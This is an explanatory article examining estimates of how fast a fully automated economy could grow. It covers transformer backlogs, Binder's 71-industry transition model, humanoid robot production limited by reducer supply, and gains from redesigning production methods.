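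Buyers who expect a queue can avoid nearly all of the slowdown by ordering early, because an order waiting in a queue doesn't tie up copper or other materials. Suppose a transformer makes up 1 per cent of a factory's value and takes two years to arrive, while everything else takes six months. If the owner orders the transformer first, the growth rate falls only from 0.594 to 0.588, even if the transformer's materials sit idle for the full two years. If the owner instead starts everything on the same day, the finished factory has to wait for its transformer, so the whole investment is held up for two years and the growth rate falls to 0.38.

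Slow equipment can account for a much larger share of a project, though. *Supply chain*, a review of conditions in 2026 by the construction consultancy Linesight, estimates that equipment with long delivery times makes up about 35 to 40 per cent of capital spending on high-tech industrial projects. If 40 per cent of a factory's value were tied up for two years, the growth rate would be 0.46. For such projects, the growth rate depends heavily on how much of the delivery time is spent on production.

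Planning ahead also cannot increase the total number of transformers. A queue that stays the same length because output keeps pace with orders mostly just schedules deliveries, but one that lengthens because orders keep exceeding output can be a sign that capacity is slow to expand. Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that US supply of power transformers is 30 per cent short of demand. If suppliers fill 70 per cent of each year's orders, the queue grows by about 22 weeks a year, close to the average increase between 2021 and 2024.

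Transformer manufacturing capacity has responded slowly to higher prices. Power Magazine reports that power transformer prices have risen by 77 per cent since 2019. Power Peak Digest, a trade site summarising Rystad's research, puts world manufacturing capacity at 4,700 gigavolt-amperes in 2025 (the total power that a year's output of transformers can handle) and forecasts that it will grow by only a little over 10 per cent by 2028. Binder's growth rate of 0.68 would require capacity to nearly double every year.

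This is good evidence that the present backlog does harm, but weaker evidence about how fast capacity could grow. Manufacturers have little reason to double their plants if they think the boom may end, and an industrial explosion would give them much stronger incentives. They are already building faster, with nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new capacity expected in 2026, up from about 90 in 2025. Power Peak Digest also reports that prices and delivery times have largely stopped rising.

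If transformer capacity really could not grow quickly, it would have to be modelled as a limit on quantity, not as a backlog added to the delay formula. In that formula, a four-year delay for 1 per cent of a factory's value still leaves growth at 0.57 a year. But if transformer output could grow by only 20 per cent a year and nobody could do without transformers, the whole economy would eventually be held to 20 per cent a year, a continuous rate of 0.18.

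In the exchange about chips under *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, Binder also argued that an economy can offset long delivery times by expanding its chip industry. This works if the industry can buy more of every machine it needs, because it then only has to keep more chips and factories in progress at once. Another commenter suggested that extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, might be hard to expand quickly, while production of chips with larger features would be much easier to expand.

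## Moving from today's industries to the fastest-growing mix

The rates above describe an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, so a rate high enough to double the economy every year does not mean that it would double in the first year of full automation. In a comment under the series, djbinder (Damon Binder's username) distinguishes between how fast things could grow from what exists today and how fast they could grow with today's technology but with equipment suited to growth.

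*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares the shares of output in the two cases:

| Industry | Share of US output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6.4 |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.8 |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4.1 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4 |

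These six industries would go from about 10 per cent of output to 62 per cent. The exact shares would differ because prices would change as the economy shifted, but the US clearly makes far too few machines and far too little metal for rapid growth. It has plenty of shops, hospitals and restaurants, but their output can't be used to build steelworks.

### Why the first doubling takes longest

Suppose the machine-and-metal economy from the earlier example has 1,000 machines. Only 50 of them make machines and metal, and the other 950 make consumer goods. People keep consuming the same amount, so the 950 machines never switch to other work.

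The 50 machines that make machines and metal can multiply at 0.625 a year, but at first they add only about 31 machines a year, or 3 per cent of the total. The economy therefore takes 4.9 years to double to 2,000 machines. The next two doublings take 1.7 and 1.3 years, approaching the steady doubling time of 1.1 years. If 100 machines had made machines and metal at the start, the first doubling would have taken 3.8 years.

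Binder also considers a case where investors build a fully automated sector from almost nothing. Each year they put a fraction s of today's output Y into it, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K grows by:

dK/dt = g·K + s·Y

If each dollar of yearly output needs κ dollars of capital, the new sector produces as much as the old economy after:

t = (1/g) · ln(1 + g·κ/s)

The US spends about 13 per cent of GDP on equipment, housing and other structures. Binder finds that if all of that went to the automated sector, total output would double in about five years. With only 0.1 per cent of GDP, doubling would still take only about twelve years. The doubling time depends on the logarithm of the investment, so the growth rate g affects it much more than the amount invested does.

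### The turnpike theorem

An economy with many industries can move from today's mix to the fastest-growing one by many routes. The turnpike theorem shows that, for a long enough plan, the best route hardly depends on what planners eventually want, such as electricity, weapons or shoes. The best plan moves to the fastest-growing mix early, stays close to it for most of the time and turns towards the final goal only near the end. The economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow named the theorem in 1958 after turnpikes, fast toll roads that are worth a detour on a long journey.

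McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, derives versions of the theorem by adding up what an economy loses while it is off the turnpike. The reasoning works roughly as follows:

1. Value all goods at the prices that go with balanced growth. In the fastest-growing mix, the value of the economy's stock multiplies by the largest possible factor each year.
2. In any clearly different mix, the factor is smaller. Suppose it is at least 20 per cent smaller.
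3. A planner could instead scrap whatever doesn't fit the fastest-growing mix and grow at full speed from the first day. Suppose this means scrapping three-quarters of the initial value.
4. Six years off the turnpike cost about as much as the scrapping, since 0.8^6 is about 0.26. A plan that spends much longer than that off the turnpike must end up with less.

The limit of about six years is the same whether the plan lasts 20 years or 200. The numbers here are invented, and the theorem alone doesn't show how long a real economy would need to move to the fastest-growing mix. The theorem is also harder to apply if technology changes, because that mix then changes too. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, studies how much of the theorem still holds in that case.

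### Binder's model with 71 industries

To estimate the time for the US, Binder simulates a planner who chooses how much each of 71 industries produces and invests. The planner faces four restrictions:

- An industry can't produce more than its installed equipment allows, though it may leave equipment idle.
- The new capital made from each good can't exceed what remains of that good after other uses, including inputs to production, replacements for worn-out capital, consumption and net exports.
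- Installed capital can't turn back into steel or concrete.
- Consumption and net exports stay at today's level.

All these restrictions involve only sums and fixed multiples, so Binder can find the best plan by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under such restrictions. The planner maximises the final size of the economy in the fastest-growing proportions. Binder therefore assumes that the economy ends up in that mix and uses the simulation to find how quickly it gets there.

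Binder treats the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size, because all production needs energy. The table shows how many years each doubling takes, excluding construction delays.

| Scenario | First doubling | Second | Third | Steady doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current use of plants | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Robots and compute priced in, current use | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
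| Robots and compute priced in, emergency use | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Even with free and unlimited labour from the first day, electricity takes four years to double. Having to build robots and data centres adds only about two months.

Binder concludes that energy production cannot double within two years, which is slightly stronger than the model supports. The model maximises the whole economy at the end of the plan, and a plan designed only to double electricity production as soon as possible might do it sooner.

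### Which industries hold growth back

Machinery and primary metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. The US makes little machinery compared with what rapid growth requires, so the planner can use most of it to make more machinery. Utilities are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth. They are already large, and homes and shops keep using their electricity, so the planner can redirect little of it.

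Utilities also need a lot of capital, mostly power stations and transmission lines that last for decades. In Binder's data, about 3 per cent of these structures wear out each year, and the firms that build them normally replace about that much and add a little more. Doubling the stock in 4.3 years means adding an average of 23 per cent of today's stock every year, nearly eight times the normal rate of replacement. The machinery and construction industries have to expand before they can build that quickly.

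The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including the amounts its suppliers use. With today's methods, the payback time for electricity is about a month, so electricity is not the input that power stations lack. The payback time for machine tools is almost the same.

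If solar panels supplied all the power and electricity replaced fossil fuels, the payback time for electricity would be 1.6 years, by far the longest of the industries listed. The economy could then grow no faster than the reciprocal of that payback time, about 0.64 a year, even if everything except energy were free. Binder's transition model uses 2017 production methods, so it assumes most of the new electricity comes from fossil fuels. A solar build-out would probably take longer than the table suggests.

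Emergency use shortens the first doubling by almost two years, partly through a one-off gain from using spare capacity. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses Federal Reserve data in which utilities run at 73 per cent of capacity. If they could run at full capacity, existing plants would supply 37 per cent more electricity, and new plants would need to provide only the other 63 per cent of the doubling. But grids keep much of that spare capacity for peak hours. Factories that run through the night could use some of it, but probably not all.

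Robots do not hold growth back in this model. Their number passes 20 million around the fourth year under emergency use and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder finds this path broadly comparable with a separate projection based on robot parts. At $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $0.6 trillion, just over 1 per cent of the value of existing US buildings and equipment. If each robot replaces four workers, about 3 million could do the work of everyone in US manufacturing. But the model has no parts list for robots, so it can't show a shortage of a specialised part.

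### Saving, construction delays and existing buildings

With consumption fixed, investment rises to more than 60 per cent of output by the second year and almost 90 per cent by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for so long, so he also limits the share of GDP that the planner can invest. The table shows the years until utilities output first doubles, assuming emergency use of plants.

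| Largest share of GDP invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

A half-year delay increases the time from 2.4 to 4.1 years because the economy must expand in several rounds, each with its own delay. Machine-makers first build plants to make more machines, those machines equip steelworks and construction firms, and only then can the economy build many power stations. Three or four successive delays would add about this much time. Binder overstates the effect a little because the model starts with nothing under construction, whereas a real economy always has some plants nearly finished.

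Investing more than about 70 per cent of GDP brings no further gain, because the machinery, metals and construction industries are too small at first to turn the extra saving into new capital.

With 50 per cent investment and a half-year delay, utilities output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. The second figure is about the steady doubling time for an economy that consumes half its output, although Binder describes it as approaching the maximum growth rate. If that pace continued, utilities output would be about 11 times today's level after ten years. Doubling every year from the start would give a thousandfold increase over the same period.

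Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling, which requires people to save much more than they do now. He describes 30 per cent as roughly today's gross saving rate, but his own figure for US consumption leaves only 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the first doubling takes almost six years even without construction delays. Binder also models consumption that grows steadily after the first year. In one such case, utilities output doubles in 3.2 years instead of 2.4, but consumption can't grow much faster than it does in that case unless the increase starts later.

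The US already has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, and Binder lets the planner demolish some of this capital and recover part of its value as construction materials, machinery and other goods. This brings the first doubling forward by a few months at most, even when the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of the value. The gain is small because people are still using most of the existing capital, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

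Binder also finds almost no benefit from postponing purchases of durable goods, which he puts at less than 2 per cent of consumption. That share looks low, since cars, furniture and other durables make up roughly a tenth of US consumer spending, though part of this pays for imports and retailers' margins. A government that stopped car sales for a few years might gain more time than Binder finds.

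### Assumptions that affect the timing

The planner has **perfect foresight**, so it invests to meet all future needs exactly. A real steelmaker would have to start building a mill before it had orders for the steel. High prices would help coordinate investment. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would make it profitable to bring idle factories back into use. In theory, the right prices could guide firms along the whole path. McKenzie derives such prices, but for a world without uncertainty. In practice, some firms would build too late and others would build the wrong plants, so the transition would take longer.

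**Full automation from the first day.** Binder acknowledges that investors may take time to redirect their money and that early automated construction could be slow while builders learn the methods. Elsewhere he argues that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That argument is reasonable for predicting the calendar year of the first doubling, but three years of slow adoption would nearly double a four-year estimate of how long the doubling takes once the technology works.

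Binder expects AI workers to be adopted faster than cars or railways were, because they would be more like skilled labourers than a new kind of equipment. He adds that the economy will probably have moved towards automation and capital goods before AI can do all the work, which would shorten the transition. In the 1,000-machine example, starting with twice as many machines in the growing industries saved a year. For the US to get a comparable head start, its machinery and metals industries would have to roughly double beforehand.

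The model holds net exports at their present level, so the US can't import extra machine tools or keep the machinery it now exports. Relaxing this assumption would help a single country that expanded before the others, but if many countries expanded at once, foreign suppliers would have little to spare. A country with a larger machinery industry than the US would also start closer to the fastest-growing mix.

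The model has only 71 industries, so each covers many different products, which the model again treats as interchangeable. Machinery includes tractors, air conditioners, turbines and machine tools. Binder says machine tools are already in short supply, yet the planner in his model can use tractor factories to make them. Suppose machine tools make up 5 per cent of machinery output but the growing economy needs them to make up 20 per cent. Machine-tool makers would have to quadruple their output to reach that share, which would take a year if each doubling took six months.

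The short payback time for machine tools suggests that their production could catch up quickly. But that figure is based on capital data for the whole machinery industry, so it wouldn't show whether machine-tool makers need unusually large amounts of equipment. It also doesn't account for how quickly they could obtain specialised parts.

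## Estimates from counting robot parts and factories

Binder's transition model can show how many robots an economy could afford to build, but not whether anyone could supply the parts. Denain and Rivière start from the parts and estimate how many robots manufacturers could build if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs and buyers wanted as many as they could get. They assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers still run everything, so the estimate covers the years before robots do much to build more robots.

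### Production so far

Besides the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, Denain and Rivière count 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every ten months, and 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling only every eight years. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months until 2031, it would reach about 75 million a year. Denain and Rivière consider this projection very speculative because the starting base is tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than work.

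The starting figure is uncertain. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025, excluding consumer and military models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts from 19,100 to over 30,000, while Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body gave a figure of more than 40,000 for China alone.

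Growth is less disputed. One of the counts that ChinaTechNews lists rose by nearly 300 per cent in a year, almost a fourfold increase, so output was still doubling about every six months. Bank of America expects growth to slow. According to Reuters, the bank forecasts 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, which means doubling about every 13 months.

### How many humanoids today's parts would allow

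The parts calculation is the fixed-proportions rule applied to a robot:

N = min(S₁/n₁, S₂/n₂, S₃/n₃, …)

N is the largest number of robots that manufacturers could build in a year. Each S is the world's yearly output of one part, and each n is how many of that part a robot contains.

The lowest ceilings come from reducers, which are gearboxes that trade speed for torque, or turning force. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor running at 3,000 revolutions a minute turns the joint at 30, with up to 100 times the torque.

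Denain and Rivière's humanoid has six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. Their figures also imply 12 strain wave reducers, the compact type used in wrists and fingers. These transmit motion by bending a flexible gear (Global Times, *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand*, 2026). The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids, and about 2 million cycloidal reducers, also enough for 500,000.

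The middle column below gives Denain and Rivière's ceilings. The last column shows how much output of each part would have to grow to support 10 million humanoids a year, the top of the range they consider plausible for 2030.

| Part | Humanoids a year from today's output | Growth needed for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
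| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | 6.7 times |
| Lead screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7 times |
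| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

Cameras, batteries, ordinary bearings and wiring would not limit production at these volumes. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 per cent of the world's cameras. Solving the reducer problem alone would raise the ceiling only to 1.25 million humanoids a year, because torque sensors and encoders would then run out. Denain and Rivière think the figures for parts other than reducers are probably too low, since public data miss some production.

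The ceilings are also too high because they assume that humanoid makers get the entire world supply. Makers of industrial arms need many of the same reducers. If existing customers kept three-quarters of the cycloidal reducers, the rest would supply 125,000 humanoids a year, not far above Bank of America's forecast for 2026. In a boom, however, humanoid makers could probably outbid many of those customers.

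Real robot design is also more flexible than fixed proportions allow. If any reducer could replace any other, 17 million reducers a year at 22 per robot would be enough for about 770,000 humanoids, only about half again as many as with fixed proportions. Designers have a reason to switch away from cycloidal reducers, which are harder to make. According to zanerobotics, in *The Technical Gap in Chinese Robot Reducers*, a cycloidal reducer combines two stages of gearing, whereas a strain wave reducer has few main parts and needs only moderate machining tolerances.

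All these numbers depend on one parts list. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the US Department of Commerce that robots have no standard parts list and that supply-chain data are poor, so any estimate of component demand is speculative.

### How fast production grew in past emergencies

The parts ceilings are for 2025. To estimate how quickly production could grow after a sudden rise in demand, Denain and Rivière look at wars. The table shows each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's, both before and after the shock.

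| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

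They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 times, based on the most comparable cases, which exclude the rubber and drone cases. When they multiply each robot type's existing growth by this range, four-legged robots would double every five to eight months, and drones, wheeled robots and arms every 10 to 16 months.

The estimate for humanoids assumes that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making about 200,000 a year and output is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 raises it to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, output would be roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

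The upper end looks too high. It requires humanoid makers to multiply their output by 5.5 each year for three years, which is faster than any case in the table, including synthetic rubber. At the rubber industry's pace, 200,000 humanoids would grow to 20 million. The result also depends on a growth trend that Denain and Rivière call anomalous. If humanoid output were doubling once a year when the shock came, their method would give 4 to 17 million.

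It is hard to say whether wars are a good guide to robot production. Robots that could replace manual workers would be worth far more than tanks, so investors would have stronger reasons to clear bottlenecks. But wartime governments could order car factories to make military vehicles, and investors in a commercial boom would have no such authority.

### Building the factories

Building a new factory delays every later step. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars, longer than the 168 days Binder gives for building it. Denain and Rivière allow six to nine months for a humanoid factory in China if cost is no constraint, instead of the usual 10 to 12. They expect more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant would be faster there. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric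 vehicles.

Denain and Rivière base their floor space estimate on RoboFab, Agility's humanoid factory, which makes 150 to 500 robots a year in 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 a year. They assume it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or 0.09 robots per square foot, which is close to the figure for car plants. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. At RoboFab's present output, it would take about 250 to 850 factories of that size, so the estimate relies heavily on humanoid assembly coming to use floor space about as efficiently as car assembly.

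Building the 20 factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. RoboFab's staffing plan has 500 people for 70,000 square feet, and at that ratio 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Denain and Rivière note that RoboFab has more workers per square foot than the car industry's range, and they expect economies of scale to lower the ratio. Even 800,000 is less than 1 per cent of China's manufacturing workforce, so labour would probably not stop the expansion.

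An estimate based only on factories can be badly wrong because it leaves out the supply of parts. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that converting car factories could produce a billion robots within five years. At 22 reducers each, those robots would need 22 billion reducers, about 1,300 years of present output. One reader objected that the bottleneck would be the flow of materials rather than the factories, and the reducer figures support that objection.

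### What happens if reducers fall short

Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. These figures are lower than the estimates based on wartime growth because much of 2028 would be spent building capacity, leaving only about two years of fast production.

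These estimates all depend on how much reducer output grows. Denain and Rivière expect it to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, in line with suppliers' plans. With a shock, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible. Making reducers requires micrometre tolerances, rather than the nanometre tolerances of chipmaking, and doesn't require clean rooms. Chinese suppliers accept low margins, invest aggressively and work close to their customers. These are good reasons to expect rapid growth, but the main text has no calculation showing why the increase would be 10- to 30-fold rather than, say, 5-fold.

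The table shows how the ceiling changes with this assumption, and what happens if each robot needs three times as many reducers.

| Reducer output compared with today | Humanoids a year, 22 reducers each | Humanoids a year, three times as many reducers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 million | 0.3 million |
| 4 times | 2 million | 0.7 million |
| 10 times | 5 million | 1.7 million |
| 20 times | 10 million | 3.3 million |
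| 30 times | 15 million | 5 million |

Recent growth in the Chinese market for strain wave reducers fits the slow end of the estimates. Global Times puts the market at 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 and expects 4.8 billion in 2026. That is an increase of about 26 per cent, a rate that would double the market in three years. If prices are falling, the number of reducers may be growing faster than their total value.

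If reducer output grew by 26 per cent a year until the end of 2027, it would reach 1.6 times its 2025 level. To reach ten times that level by the end of 2030, output would then have to multiply by 1.8 each year for three years, or by 2.5 each year for two years if new plants produced nothing until 2029. US fighter production grew faster than that. A thirtyfold increase would require output to multiply by 2.7 each year for three years or by 4.3 for two, close to the fastest wartime cases. If reducer output grew as fast as artillery shell production has since the invasion of Ukraine, it would reach about eight times its 2025 level, enough for 3.9 million humanoids. Tenfold growth by 2030 therefore seems reasonable in a wartime-sized boom, but thirtyfold growth seems unlikely.

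Individual companies can grow much faster. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the Shanghai firm EYOU sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship over a million in 2026. But the 2026 figure is the company's own forecast, and a small firm can grow by taking customers from others. A million joints would equip only about 45,000 humanoids at 22 joints each.

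EYOU's brand director said that the company's focus is shifting from whether it has the parts to whether they are reliable. Reliability matters more when a robot has many joints. If each of 22 joints had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, about a fifth of the robots would have at least one failure. Suppliers who expanded quickly by lowering quality would need part of their output for repairs.

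The right-hand column of the table matters if humanoids get much better hands. Denain and Rivière's parts list describes a low- to medium-end robot whose hands are not very dexterous. They say that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (the motors that move the joints) per hand, and that such designs could at least triple the number of reducers needed. With one reducer per actuator, two such hands would add 100 reducers to the original 22, making more than five times as many. A tripling would fit about 50 actuators across both hands. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing plants may not be able to make them.

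A tripled requirement is a serious possibility for Optimus-like robots, but not for every robot that could do useful factory work. Warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and Denain and Rivière point out that better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers. Some hands also don't need reducers. Tao and Zhang describe one from the company BrainCo with direct-drive joints, which the motor moves without a reducer.

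### How far back the parts count goes

Denain and Rivière look mainly one tier up the supply chain. They count reducers but not the bearings, steel and machine tools that reducer makers need. Forethought's robot price, by contrast, includes the costs of every supplier in the chain, but it doesn't measure how much those suppliers can produce.

The parts count treats bearings as plentiful because the world makes tens of billions a year, but it could miss a shortage of the specific types that robots need. Gasgoo's *Zhenhua Bearing's Robot Joint Bearings Enter Volume Supply* (2026) lists separate uses for bearings in strain wave reducers, joint modules and fingertip pivots. A strain wave reducer needs a thin bearing that flexes as it turns, so a washing machine bearing would not work. Other parts are missing from world supply figures because nobody sells them yet. At a robotics conference in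 August 2026, a robot maker's vice-president said that companies often have to develop components themselves (Zhang Jiaxing, *世界机器人大会上，专家热议*, 2026).

Machine tools could limit growth in the same way. In an invented example, one grinding machine can finish the gears for 10,000 planetary reducers a year. Expanding output from 3 million to 60 million would require 5,700 more machines. If their makers could deliver only 1,000 a year, the expansion would take almost six years, however much money the reducer makers had. Global Times' *Chinese scientists achieve major breakthrough in precision machining research for humanoid robot* (2026) describes grinding as a slow and expensive way to make ball screws for robot joints, which are among the parts in the table.

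To avoid grinding, the researchers in that article are studying how to cut hardened screws on a lathe. Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and gears, is replacing machining with stamping for one type of robot reducer, and its head in China told the August conference that this would speed up supply. The company plans to mass-produce gearboxes for humanoids in 2027. According to The Robot Report, it has supplied more than 2 million strain wave gearboxes made by forming in ten years, but building 10 million humanoids a year would require 120 million strain wave reducers annually.

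Car-parts makers could supply some of the missing capacity. A manager at the Chinese carmaker Chery estimated that about 70 per cent of the car industry's capabilities would transfer to robotics, and Tao and Zhang mention a firm that forges car parts and now also makes robot housings. But housings are easy to switch to, and the remaining 30 per cent could well include the most precise components, which limit production.

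### Comparison with Binder's robot numbers

Binder's simulated economy has 20 million robots by about the fourth year, which he considers broadly comparable with Denain and Rivière's projection. But his figure counts all existing robots, while theirs counts one year's production. A stock of 20 million that doubles every year needs about 14 million new robots a year.

To compare the two, suppose annual humanoid output grows at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million at the end of 2030. Factories would build about 4.5 to 7.5 million robots in those three years, and another year of the same growth would bring the total to between 13 and 28 million. Binder's 20 million is within this range, but so would be the results of many other models. If production followed the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, the total after four years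 would be only 4 to 8 million.

Binder's estimate counts time from when machines can do all the work, whereas Denain and Rivière's counts from a jump in demand, with people still doing the work in an otherwise ordinary economy. Binder also assumes that factories run day and night and that people hold down their consumption. His robots cost $30,000 each and could be of any kind, while theirs are humanoids with a specific list of parts.

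The agreement is therefore little evidence that suppliers could keep up. If reducer output could not grow, Denain and Rivière's ceiling would stay at 500,000 humanoids a year, but Binder's result would not change, because his model does not include reducers. If his 20 million robots were humanoids with 22 reducers each, they would need 440 million, or about 26 years of current world output.

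## What changes when production methods can change

The growth rates given so far from Binder assume that every industry keeps its 2017 recipe, with robots doing the work that people did. Binder says these recipes suit a robot economy poorly because companies designed them around human workers and human wages. A steelmaker that pays a worker $70,000 a year has good reason to buy a machine that does the same job, and at a real interest rate of about 5 per cent it can afford one that lasts 30 years. In an automated economy, robots and computing would do the worker's job for about 8 per cent of today's wage, and the money spent on equipment could double in about a year if invested elsewhere. Producers would then want more labour and less equipment.

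In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow if producers changed their recipes using only methods that exist now or existed in the past. He starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which assumes emergency use of plants and shortened delays. With better recipes, his central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, so the economy would double every four to eight months.

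### Four ways to change a recipe

A factory without people doesn't need offices, a car park or a payroll department. Binder removes every input that exists only for staff. The largest capital saving comes from office and commercial buildings, and the largest saving in yearly purchases comes from office rent, followed by management and administrative services. He also takes 10 per cent off the cost of things that people operate or occupy, such as trucks with driver's cabs, and removes part of the spending on lawyers, accountants and consultants. Those two adjustments are rough guesses, but the case for removing offices is strong. All these cuts together raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

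AI could also bring average plants closer to the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes AI could close only a third of this gap, the part Bloom and colleagues link to management, research, information technology and workers' education. The rest reflects location, pricing and measurement errors. Closing a third of the gap would make the average plant about 12 per cent more productive, and Binder assumes 10 per cent for other industries. He also assumes half of the gain only saves labour, which is cheap by then, so the effect on growth is modest.

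Binder's figure is far below the two- to fourfold gain that Forethought expects from AI management. It is the better-supported estimate of the gain from catching up with today's best plants, but AI might eventually run plants better than anyone does now.

Binder's third change is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so nearly all of the machine's output would come when that output was tiny relative to the economy. In an invented example of how growth changes the best choice, the cost of capital is 5 per cent a year today and 80 per cent in the fast-growing economy.

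| Building | Yearly cost at 5% | Yearly cost at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $100, lasts 30 years | $5 + $3.30 wear = $8.30 | $80 + $3.30 wear = $83.30 |
| Costs $60, lasts 10 years | $3 + $6 wear = $9 | $48 + $6 wear = $54 |

It is hard to know how much cheaper equipment can get. Foundations have to carry a certain load however soon the owner plans to replace the building, and a power line needs enough metal to carry its current. Binder tests a uniform 10 per cent reduction in capital, which he considers conservative, and a separate ceiling on the reduction for each type of equipment. The ceilings are estimates by Anthropic's AI model Claude, which listed each type's main components and judged how far designers could slim them down, but no measurements support these estimates. Reductions up to the ceilings would, on their own, raise growth from 0.68 to almost 0.85 a year, with about half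 of the gain coming from factories and other non-residential buildings.

Finally, producers could use more robot labour and less specialised machinery. Binder gives each industry a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function for labour and capital and lets the industry choose the cheapest mix. With his central value for the elasticity, half of the industries cut their other equipment per unit of output by more than half, and half of them more than double their robots and computing. He warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously, because economists estimated the elasticity from small changes in wages, but he applies it to a fall of more than 90 per cent.

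This change also depends on cheap AI. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, they would cost 80 per cent of today's wage, and there would be little reason to replace machines with labour. In a comment, djbinder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth a great deal, but he expects those costs to fall quickly. A production method that uses more robot labour and less capital overall could also worsen a shortage of robot parts, because it increases demand for reducers and chips.

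### The combined growth rates

All the rates below assume emergency use of plants, shortened delays and priced robots and computing.

| Changes included | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Offices and other inputs for staff removed | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| All four changes, central assumption about equipment life | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| All four changes, equipment redesigned up to the ceilings | 1.41 | 5.9 months |

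Binder is most confident about removing inputs for staff, which provides about a third of the gain in the central case. The management estimate ranks second because it uses official data on real plants, although its even split between saving labour and saving everything else is close to a guess. Labour substitution has been studied extensively, but for much smaller price changes. Redesigned equipment has the weakest support, especially at the ceilings. A cautious reader might therefore use 0.88 and treat higher values as plausible but much less certain.

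These rates leave out rising mining costs and the switch away from fossil fuels, and the second omission could be large. In the fourth part of the series, Binder calculates growth without delays for an economy that no longer has offices. Growth is 1.15 a year with today's energy sources but only 0.48 if solar panels supply the power and electricity replaces fossil fuels. Electrification could therefore more than cancel the gain from removing offices.

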